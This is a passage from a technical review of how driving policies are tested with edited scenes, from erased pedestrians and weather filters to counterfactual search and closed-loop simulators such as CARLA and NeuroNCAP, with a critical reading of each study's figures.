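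Because these plans are open loop, the car might still brake when it plans again a moment later. At 4 m/s this could be early enough for a pedestrian 9 m ahead, because stopping at 4 m/s² takes 2 m. At 8 m/s stopping takes 8 m, so the car would have to brake almost immediately. A good plan should still include any later braking that falls within the 2.5 seconds. The test therefore shows that the policies rarely planned to avoid the pedestrian, but it can't show how many would have hit her.

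### Short plans that look safe

A policy can avoid hitting pedestrians even when its plans don't depend on them. If it plans only 6 m ahead over the next 2.5 seconds and the pedestrian stands 9 m away, the plan ends 3 m short of her whether or not she is in the image. DiffusionDrive planned half the distance the human drove. At 8 m/s, its plans collided with the pedestrian in 7.6% of cases when she was visible and in 9.2% when she was removed from the image, so most of its safety came from short plans. SimLingo planned more than twice the human distance and collided in about 40% of cases whether or not she was visible. Its developers trained it in the CARLA simulator, and the unfamiliar look of real images may explain part of this result.

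Planned distance doesn't fully explain the differences in collisions. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 planned similar distances, but AutoVLA collided almost three times as often at 8 m/s. DiffusionDriveV2 had the fewest collisions, although DiffusionDrive and LTF planned shorter paths. DiffusionDriveV2 also had the largest safety gain, so its few collisions may be partly due to a real response.

DiffusionDrive's safety record depends on its short plans, so further training that taught it to cover a normal distance could expose its weak response to pedestrians. An overall benchmark score doesn't reveal this weakness. AutoVLA had the best score of the six models on all 783 Singapore scenes in the NAVSIM test data, but it came fifth on the 246 scenes with a pedestrian nearby.

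Plans can also change when they shouldn't. For pedestrians who required no reaction, the steadiness score described earlier, which is 1 for an unchanged plan, ranged from 0.44 for SimLingo to 0.84 for Alpamayo 1.5. If the shift were the same in every scene, these scores would correspond to shifts of about 0.41 m and 0.09 m. SimLingo had the largest unnecessary shifts and no measurable safety gain.

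### From Boston to Singapore

Yang and colleagues tested whether results from one city hold in another. They measured the policies on 88 frames from Boston, where traffic drives on the right, and wrote down seven predictions before calculating anything for 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Alpamayo 1.5 replaced an earlier version during the study, so the test covers only the other five policies.

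| Prediction for Singapore | Held? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio is below 1 for every policy | Yes | Highest upper confidence limit 0.70 |
| The safety gain stays below 0.15, including its confidence interval | No | Upper limits of 0.18 and 0.20 for two policies |
| The policies keep their order by planned distance | Yes | Rank correlation 0.90 |
| They keep their order by steadiness | Yes | Rank correlation 0.60 |
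| More than 70% of the measured values stay in their Boston range | No | 60% |
| Policies whose responses to removal and relighting point in more different directions vary less between cities | No | Strong correlation in the opposite direction |
| SimLingo collides most, and removing the pedestrian changes its rate by less than 3 points | Yes | Change of 2.7 points |

Four of the seven predictions held. Writing them down in advance prevented the researchers from choosing only the comparisons that worked, but a rank correlation over five policies is weak evidence. The steadiness prediction required a correlation of at least 0.60, exactly the value they found, and required SimLingo to come last. A random order would meet both conditions about 9% of the time. The prediction about the safety gain failed because the confidence intervals were too wide. The measured gains stayed below 0.12 in both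 cities, so the failure doesn't show that the policies became good at yielding. Both cities are in nuScenes, so the test changed the streets and the side of the road but kept the same cameras.

### How many frames a conclusion needs

To find out how much data each conclusion requires, Yang and colleagues drew random samples from the 170 frames that all six policies shared. They fitted the spread of the results with

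$$\text{spread}(n)=a\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{170}},$$

where $n$ is the sample size and $a$ depends on the measure and the policy. Going from 14 frames to 51 cuts the spread by a little more than half.

Fourteen frames were enough to show that relighting moved the plan further than removal for every policy. Fifty-one frames were enough to show that four of the policies planned distances different from the human's. For AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, whose distances were close to the human's, this would take hundreds or thousands of frames. When the policies were ranked by planned distance on random samples of ten frames, the ranking roughly matched the one over all 170 frames (a rank correlation of at least 0.6) in 96% of the samples. For steadiness, samples of 40 frames met the same threshold 99% of the time. It was much harder to tell whether the safety gain differed from zero, because few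 frames contain a pedestrian who requires a reaction. This takes between 57 and 1,326 frames, depending on the policy.

The smaller numbers are probably optimistic because a few dozen frames come from only 3 to 13 recorded scenes, and frames from the same street resemble each other. The formula also makes the spread zero at 170 frames, so the spread measures agreement with this collection. More frames wouldn't correct a fault they all share, such as a filter that is too dark.

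### What an edit leaves behind

The detector can confirm that a pedestrian is gone but can't rule out remaining traces of her. Her shadow may extend well beyond the 9 extra pixels, and deleting the laser points on her body doesn't restore the missing points behind her. As noted earlier, patches pasted onto empty road accounted for 5–17% of the effect of removal.

People can catch some of what a detector misses. Manalu and colleagues, who erase objects that a model names in its reasoning, had five people rate three removal tools on a scale from 1 to 5. ObjectClear, which also removes shadows, reflections and glare, averaged 4.61, while the other two scored 3.40 and 3.65. The researchers also discarded edits that left traces of the erased object, such as the red glow of a car's tail lights.

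If a model takes input from several cameras or frames, a pedestrian erased from one image may still appear in another. Yang and colleagues edited only the VLAs' front-camera images and used only frames in which no other camera showed her. They don't report erasing her from earlier frames. If she was still visible there, those frames would be evidence that she was nearby, which would partly justify an unchanged plan. Manalu and colleagues erased each object from every camera and frame in which it appeared.

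Unfamiliar recordings can also weaken a model's response. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserts hazards across all cameras and frames instead of removing people. In its tests, Alpamayo 1.5 reacted more on NVIDIA's own recordings than on NAVSIM's, while AutoVLA barely reacted even on NAVSIM, which is part of its training data. The AutoVLA result supports the finding from removal, but the figures for Alpamayo 1.5 may understate how strongly it reacts when given its usual inputs.

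### Removing every object in turn

Removing each object in a scene separately shows which ones influence the plan most. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, did this for 210 nuScenes frames, producing 3,062 edited images. They gave each edited image to Alpamayo 1 and compared the average of its sampled paths with the average for the original frame. Removing a bus moved the plan by 0.66 m on average, a traffic light by 0.48 m, a person by 0.46 m and a car by 0.35 m. Some results make little sense for driving. Removing a fire hydrant moved the plan by 0.54 m on average, and in one scene removing a tennis racket moved it more than removing any other object.

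Random variation probably explains part of this. Panda and colleagues ran the model with three seeds, and only 5.7% of the objects kept the same rank within their scene. Random ranks would have agreed less than 1% of the time, so the ranking contains some information but is a poor guide to any single object. The average shifts also include run-to-run variation, because the study doesn't subtract the shift between repeated runs on an unedited frame. The model also ran under unusual conditions, with one still image from the front camera and the other cameras blanked.

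Larger objects tended to move the plan more. This could be because large objects in the image are usually close to the car, or because removing them leaves a larger area to inpaint. The study can't separate these explanations, even with its measurements inside the network. In the last layers of the language model, the difference at the removed object's position reached about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks but stayed near zero for cars, which fits both explanations. In the vision encoder, which processes the image first, the reported difference is about $-10^{-7}$. The measure is 1 minus a cosine, which cannot be negative, so these values are rounding errors and don't support Panda and colleagues' conclusion that the inpainted area is more uniform than the original.

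In a simulator, researchers can delete an object without leaving a hole in the scene. *Attention Is Not Relevance* does this in CARLA with PlanT 2.0, a policy that takes a list of objects as input instead of images.

Even with cleaner deletion, testers must still decide which objects matter. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes a cautious rule of deleting only stationary objects well clear of the car's path and leaving doubtful ones in place. It also describes how such a test can miss an error. If a planner already hides the objects it has classified as irrelevant, deleting them changes nothing, and the planner scores a perfect 1.00 even if the classification was wrong.

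Removing one object at a time also misses causes when two or more would each be enough on their own. If two pedestrians block the road, the car should wait even when either one is removed, so neither seems to have any influence. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) proposes starting from an empty road and adding one road user at a time, which would show that each pedestrian is reason enough to stop. However, starting from an empty road removes the combinations that can make a road user matter, such as when a parked van forces a cyclist into the car's lane.

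## Automated search for small changes that alter a decision

Researchers can choose an edit, such as erasing a pedestrian or relighting a street, and then look at the model's response. Software can also search for edits, either by trying thousands and reporting those after which the decision seems wrong, or by starting from the opposite decision and calculating an edit that leads to it. Such searches can expose weaknesses nobody thought to test for, but they don't measure how often those weaknesses matter in traffic.

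### Testing without a known right answer

Someone who tests a steering model on thousands of edited images rarely knows the correct steering angle for each one. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. In metamorphic testing, the tester avoids it by stating a relation that must hold between the outputs for two related inputs, then looking for pairs that violate it. For example, a program that computes sines should satisfy $\sin(-x)=-\sin(x)$. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still run the program on 0.7 and −0.7, and if the two answers don't add up to zero, the program is faulty.

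For driving, let $\theta(x)$ be the steering angle a model predicts for image $x$, and $t(x)$ the same image with a different sky. A simple relation is

$$\lvert\theta(t(x))-\theta(x)\rvert\le\varepsilon .$$

Suppose the bound $\varepsilon$ is 10°. A model that steers 2° left under a blue sky and 3° right under a grey one passes, because the difference is 5°. If it steers 9° right instead, the difference is 11° and the tester records a violation. A model that ignores the image and always steers 2° left would also pass.

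A bound of 10° is much stricter if it applies to the angle of the steering wheel rather than the front wheels. If a car with 2.8 m between its axles holds a 10° error at the front wheels, it drifts about 3 m sideways over 10 m of road, nearly the width of a lane. A steering wheel typically turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels, so a 10° error at the steering wheel causes a drift of only about 0.2 m over the same distance.

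### DeepTest

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three models from a competition run by the online school Udacity. All three predict only a steering angle. DeepTest alters images by changing their brightness or contrast, by blurring, shifting, stretching or rotating them, or by adding rain or fog with Photoshop filters.

DeepTest chooses among combinations of edits by tracking which of the network's neurons (its individual computing units) each image activates. It keeps a combination if the new image activates neurons that no earlier image did, then edits that image further. Starting from 100 images, this raised the share of activated neurons in one part of Chauffeur from 46% to 88%. Activating more neurons is meant to test more of the network's behaviour, but the evidence that it does is mixed. The share of activated neurons had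 a rank correlation of 0.78 with the steering angle in Epoch, but only about −0.1 in the other two models. In the largest part of Rambo, 100 unedited images already activated 97% of the neurons, yet Rambo had by far the most failures.

DeepTest's relation compares the model with the human driver. It records a violation when

$$(\hat\theta-\theta_t)^2>\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the human's angle, $\theta_t$ the model's angle on the edited image, and MSE the model's average squared error on the original images. Tian and colleagues divide all angles by the maximum of 25°. Chauffeur's average squared error is 0.06, so with $\lambda=5$ it may deviate from the human by $\sqrt{0.3}\approx0.55$, or about 14°. Epoch has an error of 0.10 and may deviate by about 18°, so the least accurate of the three models gets the easiest test.

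This relation doesn't measure consistency directly. Suppose the human drove straight ahead. If Chauffeur steered 13° left in the original image and 14° left in fog, DeepTest would report a violation, although the fog changed the angle by only 1°. If Chauffeur switched from 13° left to 13° right in fog, DeepTest would report no violation.

The number of violations depends heavily on $\lambda$. The table gives the totals for the three models.

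| $\lambda$ | Simple edits | Rain | Fog | Combinations found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 |
| 5 | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 |

Tian and colleagues chose $\lambda=5$ and reported 6,339 errors. Nearly two-thirds of these (4,112) came from a single model, Rambo, with the fog filter.

They then checked the reported errors by eye and judged 130 to be false alarms because the model's angle was safe. These make up 2% of all reported errors but 8% of those from simple edits. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective, and nobody outside the team repeated them.

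For the simple edits, they had already tried to prevent false alarms by using only settings that left the model's average error almost unchanged, because a large rotation, for example, may change the correct steering angle. However, this rule also hides serious faults. If slightly brightening the images made a model fail on most of them, its average error would rise and the rule would exclude that setting from the count.

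### DeepRoad

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argue in *DeepRoad* that DeepTest's artificial rain and fog look so unrealistic that either the model or the image could be responsible for a failure. They trained an image generator on 1,000 video frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube, then used it to redraw sunny Udacity recordings in those conditions. Their relation directly compares the model's steering angles for the original and redrawn images. The table shows how many image pairs exceeded the loosest and strictest of their four bounds on the difference between the angles.

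| Model | Snow, above 10° | Snow, above 40° | Rain, above 10° | Rain, above 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above Rwightman in the competition, so accuracy on ordinary images did not predict consistency.

All 5,279 of Autumn's violations in rain exceeded 40°, which suggests that the model failed completely on these images. Zhang and colleagues suspect that not using earlier frames as a memory hurt its performance. Another possible explanation is that the generator redraws each frame separately, while Autumn works from optical flow, the apparent motion between successive frames. Small differences between the redrawn frames could therefore create false motion in its input. Rambo, which failed often in DeepTest's fog, also takes the differences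 between successive frames as input. Realistic tests of such models need frames that form a realistic sequence, in addition to looking realistic individually.

Zhang and colleagues present sample images as evidence of realism and do not count false alarms. They report failure counts without saying how many frames each count covers, so readers cannot calculate failure rates.

### Relations from traffic rules

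DeepTest and DeepRoad look for decisions that change when they shouldn't. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMT*, also test relevant changes, using language models to turn traffic rules into relations. From the rule that drivers must stop at a red light, for example, they derive the relation that a car approaching an intersection should slow down if the tester adds a red light. The process has four steps:

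1. Three language models each turn a rule into a relation with a type of road, a change to the scene and an expected response. GPT-4o checks the candidates with three yes-or-no questions, and the best one goes into a database.
2. GPT-4o describes a recorded scene, including its weather, road type and nearby objects. The tool adds the car's recorded speed and steering.
3. It then selects a relation that suits the scene, preferring those it has used least.
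4. An image generator adds the object or changes the weather, and a video generator turns the edited image into a short driving sequence.

Liang and colleagues applied this to 217 recordings from Germany and 167 from California, with 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules. They report that the valid tests were up to five times as diverse as those from nine relations written by experts. They also report up to 20.55% more violations, but false alarms also raise that count, so a higher one isn't necessarily better.

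This method can produce false alarms in new ways. A car that has already stopped can't slow down for an added red light, so the tool takes the recorded speed into account. GPT-4o's three questions concern only the wording of the relation, so the image generator could still add a traffic light that faces a side street. Such a relation also gives the direction of the correct response but not its size.

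Liang and colleagues accept that their videos are not perfectly realistic, but argue that a failure to slow down for an added pedestrian is still a valid safety concern. This is convincing if the pedestrian is clearly visible in the generated video. Otherwise, Zhang and colleagues' objection to DeepTest applies here too.

*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also combines metamorphic testing with image generation. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes generators that create whole traffic situations from a map or user-chosen traffic rules. These generators are useful for finding difficult situations, but they don't produce scene pairs by themselves.

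The same kind of relation works for models that plan paths, with a limit on how far the planned path moves instead of how much the steering angle changes. The test of Alpamayo-R1 with fog and noise, described earlier, effectively did this, although the researchers chose the edits themselves instead of searching for them.

### Searching for the smallest meaningful edit

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to be different in a scene for the model to decide differently. It is an edited image that is as close as possible to the original but leads to a different decision. The edit should also be meaningful, so that a person can see what changed.

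*STEEX*, a method by Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues from 2022, finds such images for street scenes:

1. A segmentation network assigns each pixel to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree.
2. An encoder describes the appearance of each class with a list of numbers, its code. All the cars in an image share one code.
3. An image generator redraws the scene from the class labels and the codes.
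4. The search adjusts the codes in 100 small steps to make the tested model choose the other decision. The class labels stay fixed, so objects can't move, appear or disappear.

The search looks for the codes $z$ that minimise

$$-\log p(z)+0.3\sum_c\lVert z_c-z_c^0\rVert^2 ,$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability the model gives to the other decision for the redrawn image, $z_c$ is the new code for class $c$, and $z_c^0$ the original one. The first term falls as the other decision becomes more likely, and the second rises as the image moves away from the original.

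Suppose a model gives "move forward" a probability of 0.1, so the objective starts at $-\log 0.1\approx2.30$. An edit with a squared distance of 2 raises the probability to 0.6 and lowers the objective to $0.51+0.60=1.11$. A larger edit, with a squared distance of 9, raises the probability to 0.95, but the objective is then $0.05+2.70=2.75$, which is worse than making no edit. The search therefore favors the smaller edit, even though it gives the new decision a lower probability. It may still fail to find an even smaller edit, because it moves step by step from a single starting point.

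*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also made it possible to move objects. Its encoder represents the scene as up to 40 "blobs", elliptical areas that roughly correspond to objects. Each blob has five numbers for its position, size, shape and rotation, and a further list that describes its appearance. The method first adjusts the blobs until the redrawn image closely matches the photograph, then adjusts them again to change the model's decision.

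To keep the edit small, OCTET penalizes the sum of the absolute changes in these numbers, while STEEX penalizes the sum of the squared changes. With squares, changing one number by 4 gives a penalty of 16, while changing four numbers by 1 each gives a penalty of only 4, so the search tends to spread an edit over many features. With absolute changes, both edits give a penalty of 4, which makes it easier to limit an edit to a few objects.

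Redrawing the photograph introduces errors before the search edits anything. Zemni and colleagues found that the tested model kept its decision in only 91.3% of images after redrawing alone. Redrawing also caused most of the unwanted visual differences. Comparing the edited image with the unedited redrawn one, rather than with the photograph, therefore better shows which features the search changed.

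### What the edits revealed

Jacob and colleagues tested a network that decides from a single image whether a car can move forward or should stop or slow down. Their search flipped the network's decision in more than 99.5% of images. This figure measures how well the search works, not the network's error rate, since a good network should also change its decision when a red light turns green.

Many of the edits changed the colour of traffic lights or switched the brake lights of the car in front on or off, so the network was using relevant features. Other edits exposed faults. Green gleams on buildings could make the network choose "move forward" and red gleams "stop", a shortcut based on colour. In one scene, turning the traffic light green was enough to change "stop" to "move forward" although a stopped car still blocked the road, which shows that the network gave too little weight to the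 car.

Zemni and colleagues examined a network that judges separately whether a car can go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. Moving the car in front closer, or making its brake lights clearer, could change the judgement about stopping. To change the judgement about turning left, the search moved parked cars closer on the left or added a double line to the road. The researchers were surprised that, in a scene where the network had not chosen "stop", brake lights on a different car were enough to make it choose "stop".

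To test whether such images help people understand a model, Zemni and colleagues trained a network with a deliberate fault that let cars on the left influence its decision about turning right. Forty volunteers familiar with deep learning each saw 16 images with the network's decisions, and half of them also saw the edited versions. All of them then predicted the network's decisions on 12 new images. The group that had seen the edited versions was right 70% of the time, while the other group was right 52.5% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing.

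When asked to describe the network's behaviour, 13 of the 20 people who had seen the edits used the word "left", and nobody in the other group did. The researchers counted using the word as noticing the fault. The edits clearly helped, but seven of those who saw them still missed the fault, and it is probably harder to notice when nobody asks about unexpected behaviour.

These results come from small networks that label single images and do not plan a path. Zemni and colleagues adapted the method to a network that marks the drivable part of the road. A driving policy would need a different target, such as a plan that ends 2 m earlier, and the search would need access to the policy's internal calculations. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* describes a newer method that edits separate objects with a diffusion model, which should make the images more realistic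 but still needs that access.

### Changes that nobody would notice

Adversarial search uses almost the same objective but can change individual pixels, so the resulting change can be too faint for a person to see. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and argue that they differ in what the changes mean to a person. STEEX and OCTET make meaningful edits more likely by allowing only images that their generators can produce.

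An adversarial pattern is far more effective than random noise of the same strength. In a simple model that adds up all pixel values with equally large positive or negative weights, the effects of random noise mostly cancel out, while an adversarial pattern shifts every term in the same direction. For an image of 512 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 393,216 values in total, the adversarial pattern has about $\sqrt{393{,}216}\approx627$ times the typical effect of random noise. Real networks are more complicated, so this figure only illustrates why testing with random noise can miss the worst case.

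Tests with random noise give a lower limit on how often a deliberate search could change a planned path. In the test of Alpamayo-R1, faint noise moved 18.8% of plans past the researchers' threshold. A perfect search among patterns of the same strength would therefore move the plan that far in at least 18.8% of those scenes. The true share could be much higher, but random noise can't be used to estimate how much.

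A camera is extremely unlikely to record an adversarial pattern by chance, so adversarial results matter mainly where someone might tamper with the images or, as in road tests with physical objects, the scene itself. DeepTest looks for conditions that a driver could meet without any attacker, so the failures it finds are more relevant to ordinary driving, provided the edited images are realistic enough.

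### Comparing the methods

| Method | Realism | Size of the edit | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTest | Crude rain and fog | Usually the whole image | Low; mostly simple filters | Light, blur, camera position, rain, fog |
| DeepRoad | Better single frames, but possible flicker | Whole image | Training an image generator on example videos | Snow and rain |
| AutoMT | Depends on the image and video generators | One object or the weather, then a new video | Several models run for every test | Changes named in 110 traffic rules |
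| STEEX | Plausible, with some loss of detail | Small changes in appearance, often to a whole class | 10,000 labelled images for training; 100 search steps per image | Appearance only |
| OCTET | Closer to the photograph than STEEX | Few objects, though redrawing adds changes | 17 days of training on one processor; about 28 seconds per image | Appearance and position |
| Adversarial search | Looks unchanged, but the pattern is artificial | Smallest to the eye | No image generator needed | Any pixel pattern within the chosen strength |

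Larger edits are sometimes more useful than the smallest ones. A barely visible pattern shows how fragile a network is but gives its developers little idea of which feature of the street the network misuses. A larger change, such as a green gleam on a building, points to a specific shortcut that developers can investigate.

### What a search can prove

A single failure proves that a weakness exists, provided that the edited image is realistic and the tester has judged the correct decision properly. It doesn't show how often the weakness would affect a car on the road, because the search targets unusual images. DeepTest's search for combinations of edits produced 1,339 images from 100 originals, and 820 of them (61%) apparently counted as errors at $\lambda=5$. That share reflects how the search selected images and how strict the relation was, and drivers don't encounter such combinations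 at anything like the same rate.

A search that finds no failure proves much less than one that finds a failure. It may have stopped too early, or the failure may require a change that the search can't make. STEEX can't add a pedestrian, for example, so it can't show whether a new pedestrian would make the model stop. If 1,000 independent scenes drawn at random from ordinary driving contain no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. A thousand unsuccessful search steps give no such limit, because they are not a random sample of ordinary driving.

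Researchers can combine the two approaches by measuring how common a discovered weakness is. After finding that green gleams can change a decision, they could add similar gleams to randomly chosen street scenes and count how often the decision changes. They could then estimate from unedited recordings how often such gleams occur. If 2% of scenes contain one and it changes the decision in 10% of those, the weakness affects about 0.2% of scenes.

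## Changed scenes in simulators that let the car drive on

If a change in lighting shifts a planned path by 20 cm, a test on recorded images can't show whether the shift matters. In a closed-loop test, the next plan starts from the car's new position and may return the car to its original path or take it further away.

Suppose a policy plans every half second, and let $e_k$ be the car's sideways distance, after step $k$, from where it would have been without the change. A simple model is

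$$e_{k+1}=g\,e_k+d,$$

where $d$ is the sideways shift that the changed scene adds at each step and $g$ is the share of the existing offset that remains after the next plan. With $g=0.5$ the policy corrects half the offset each time, and with $g=1.5$ it makes the offset half as large again. In the table, a brief change shifts only the first plan, while a lasting one adds another 0.2 m every time.

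| Step | Brief change, $g=0.5$ | Brief change, $g=1.5$ | Lasting change, $g=0.5$ | Lasting change, $g=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| 2 | 0.10 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.50 m |
| 3 | 0.05 m | 0.45 m | 0.35 m | 0.95 m |
| 4 | 0.03 m | 0.68 m | 0.38 m | 1.63 m |
| 5 | 0.01 m | 1.01 m | 0.39 m | 2.64 m |

A car 1.85 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has about 0.83 m to spare on each side. With $g=1.5$, even the brief change takes the car out of the lane by the fifth step. With $g=0.5$, the lasting change leaves it 0.4 m off its line but still in the lane. The first plan is the same in all four cases, so an open-loop test would measure the same plan displacement in each.

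Offsets can grow because the car's direction also changes. At 10 m/s, a car that points 1° to the left drifts another 17 cm left every second, even with its wheels straight. The policy also sees the road from a position that human drivers rarely reach, so its training data may contain few examples of how to recover. In real policies $g$ isn't constant, and a policy that corrects small offsets may still fail to correct large ones.

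### Changing the season, weather or time of day

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested how well policies drive when up to three conditions differ from those in training. They used VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into views from nearby positions, so the car can leave the recorded line. They varied five factors:

- type of scene: rural or urban
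- season: spring, summer, autumn or winter
- weather: dry, rain or snow
- time: day or night
- other road users: cars or animals

The policies turn camera images into steering and throttle. In the main comparison, they learned from 14 recordings of rural roads with cars, in dry summer daylight. Some were small networks without general pretraining, including a convolutional network (CNN), which detects local patterns, and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the image into patches and relates them. Others combined a small ViT with image features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, which are large networks already trained on general images.

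Each test drive lasted at most 200 steps at 30 images per second, or just under 7 seconds. It counted as a success if nothing ended it early. The table gives the percentage of successful drives, which the researchers also call accuracy, for each number of changed factors.

| Policy | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, single image | 100 | 40.88 | 40.66 | 39.20 |
| ViT, single image | 100 | 63.28 | 56.28 | 49.43 |
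| ViT, 16 images | 61.0 | 60.51 | 46.32 | 36.91 |
| CNN with memory, 16 images | 59.0 | 54.02 | 45.25 | 39.36 |
| ViT with DINO features | – | 86.20 | 81.86 | 85.33 |
| ViT with CLIP features | – | 86.89 | 84.77 | 89.18 |
| ViT with BLIP-2 features | 100 | 88.96 | 87.55 | 89.82 |

The first change caused most of the single-image ViT's drop in performance. Mallak and Maalouf describe the policies that use 16 images as more resilient to it, but these policies already failed on about 40% of drives in the training conditions, so their success rate could not fall as far.

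The policy with BLIP-2 features was the most robust but needed about 2.4 seconds per decision. A real car at 10 m/s would travel 24 m in that time. CLIP features gave nearly the same success rates at about 67 milliseconds per decision.

The averages for different numbers of changes cover different conditions, so the rise in the average from two changes to three doesn't mean that a third change helped. For the BLIP-2 policy, the averages cover five conditions with one change, seven with two and three with three. With one change, the policy succeeded on 92% to 98% of drives in four conditions but only 60.6% in the fifth, an urban street by day. It did better on urban streets at night (84.8%) or in rain (80.7%).

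Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lights may make edges easier to see at night. Another possible explanation is that the night recording follows an easier street, since VISTA builds its scenes from real drives and the researchers kept the training scenes out of the tests. Day and night conditions are therefore not necessarily a scene pair.

Averaged over the policies, moving from rural to urban roads reduced success by 31.2%, and moving from day to night reduced it by 31.0%. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10.3%, and rain by 6.9%. The order of difficulty depends on the policy, as the BLIP-2 policy's success fell 39.4 points on the urban street but only 7.9 at night. The largest single drop, 84.6% from autumn to spring, may come from one policy, since the paper describes only one autumn-trained policy, which learned from a single recording.

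The effects also weren't additive. Changing from rural to urban and from day to night together reduced performance by 28.6%, slightly less than either change alone. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced it by 81.0%.

The most harmful changes are large, since a city street differs from a country road in almost every visible feature and night alters every pixel. Light rain or a different kind of road user is closer to the small changes discussed so far. The study measures only whether the drive succeeds, so two drives at very different speeds could both count as successes, and 7 seconds may be too short to expose an error that grows slowly.

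Training conditions also mattered. With five recordings each, a ViT trained in winter snow succeeded on 98.0% of drives after one change, compared with 65.5% for one trained in summer. After three changes, the gap was smaller, with success rates of 40.5% and 36.3%. Mallak and Maalouf report that increasing the training data from 5 to 14 recordings raised average success by 11.8 points, but the 5 recordings were from spring and the 14 from summer. When both sets are from summer, the gain is only 4.8 points.

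### One change on the same road

In CARLA, a tester can change one thing and keep the rest of the road identical. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of routes this way, averaging 219 m. The two routes in a pair have the same road, starting positions, traffic and goal, but one contains a change that the standard CARLA scenarios lack. The researchers tested seven learned policies, each with three random seeds.

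On the changed routes, success rates fell by an average of 22.8% relative to their original values. SimLingo's success rate fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. Nearly all the changed routes were solvable, since the success rate of a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's own data fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%.

The table covers the four policies that drove reliably on the unchanged routes. The score combines the success rate with CARLA's driving score, which also penalises traffic violations.

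| Type of change | Example | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Something that requires no reaction | A construction site in the next lane | Small |
| A new appearance for something that requires slowing down | An animal in place of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| A new appearance or layout for something to steer around | A construction site without its warning sign | 33.6% |
| A situation that requires a rarely practised action | Both lanes completely blocked | 53.6% |

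The first three types leave the basic decision the same, and the policies performed well on two of them. They performed worst when they had to do something new. When a wall blocked the road, the scores of all four policies fell from around 100 to zero. Most of the walls carried a picture of a road, which partly explains why policies that rely on cameras failed, but TransFuser++ also has LiDAR and still failed.

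At the construction sites, the score of PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact positions of objects, fell from 100 to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to zero when they removed the main sign. The road was still obstructed in both cases, so the policies had learned the shortcut of responding to the usual markers of a construction site instead of the blocked lane.

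A model can score highly and still react unnecessarily. Objects that blocked nothing made PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drive about 10% slower on average, and PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox on the centreline. In *PlanT 2.0* (2025), the same researchers had already found that the model was oversensitive to traffic cones in open-loop tests. The closed-loop test confirmed that a fault in the model's plans also affected its driving.

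A lower score doesn't always mean more danger. When snow or stickers covered part of a stop sign, the share of SimLingo's drives with a stop violation rose from 6% to 33%. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

### Moving cars in a reconstructed street

CARLA gives exact control, but its streets look artificial. Reconstruction starts from a recording of a real street instead. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, used a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns the colour and density of each point in a scene and can then produce images from new viewpoints. It stores vehicles separately from the background, so researchers can remove them, move them or give them new paths. The simulation repeats four steps:

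1. The NeRF renders what the cameras would see from the car's current position.
2. The policy plans a path from these images.
3. A controller turns the path into steering and acceleration.
4. A simple model of the car calculates its next position, direction and speed.

The researchers used 14 nuScenes recordings and added another vehicle on a collision course with the car. The added vehicle stood in the car's lane, came towards the car or crossed from the side. If the car did not react, the two would collide after about 4 seconds. The researchers ran each scenario 100 times with small variations in the added vehicle's position, direction and speed.

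The researchers tested VAD and UniAD, another policy from 2023. Both also detect other road users, so they could add a correction that moves the planned path away from detected obstacles. They compared the policies with a simple rule that keeps the car going straight at constant speed and brakes if the policy's own detector finds something less than 2 seconds ahead. The table gives the collision rates.

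| Driver | Stationary vehicle | Oncoming vehicle | Crossing vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, uncorrected | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| VAD, uncorrected | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| UniAD, corrected | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, corrected | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detector | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Braking rule with VAD's detector | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

The results are clearest for the stationary vehicle. At a distance of 5 to 15 m, UniAD detected it 97% of the time and VAD 100%, yet their uncorrected plans usually ran into it. The braking rule used the same detections and nearly always stopped the car in time, so missed detections can't explain most of these collisions. Plans also barely responded to a hazard in open-loop tests that removed pedestrians, but the simulator shows the resulting collisions.

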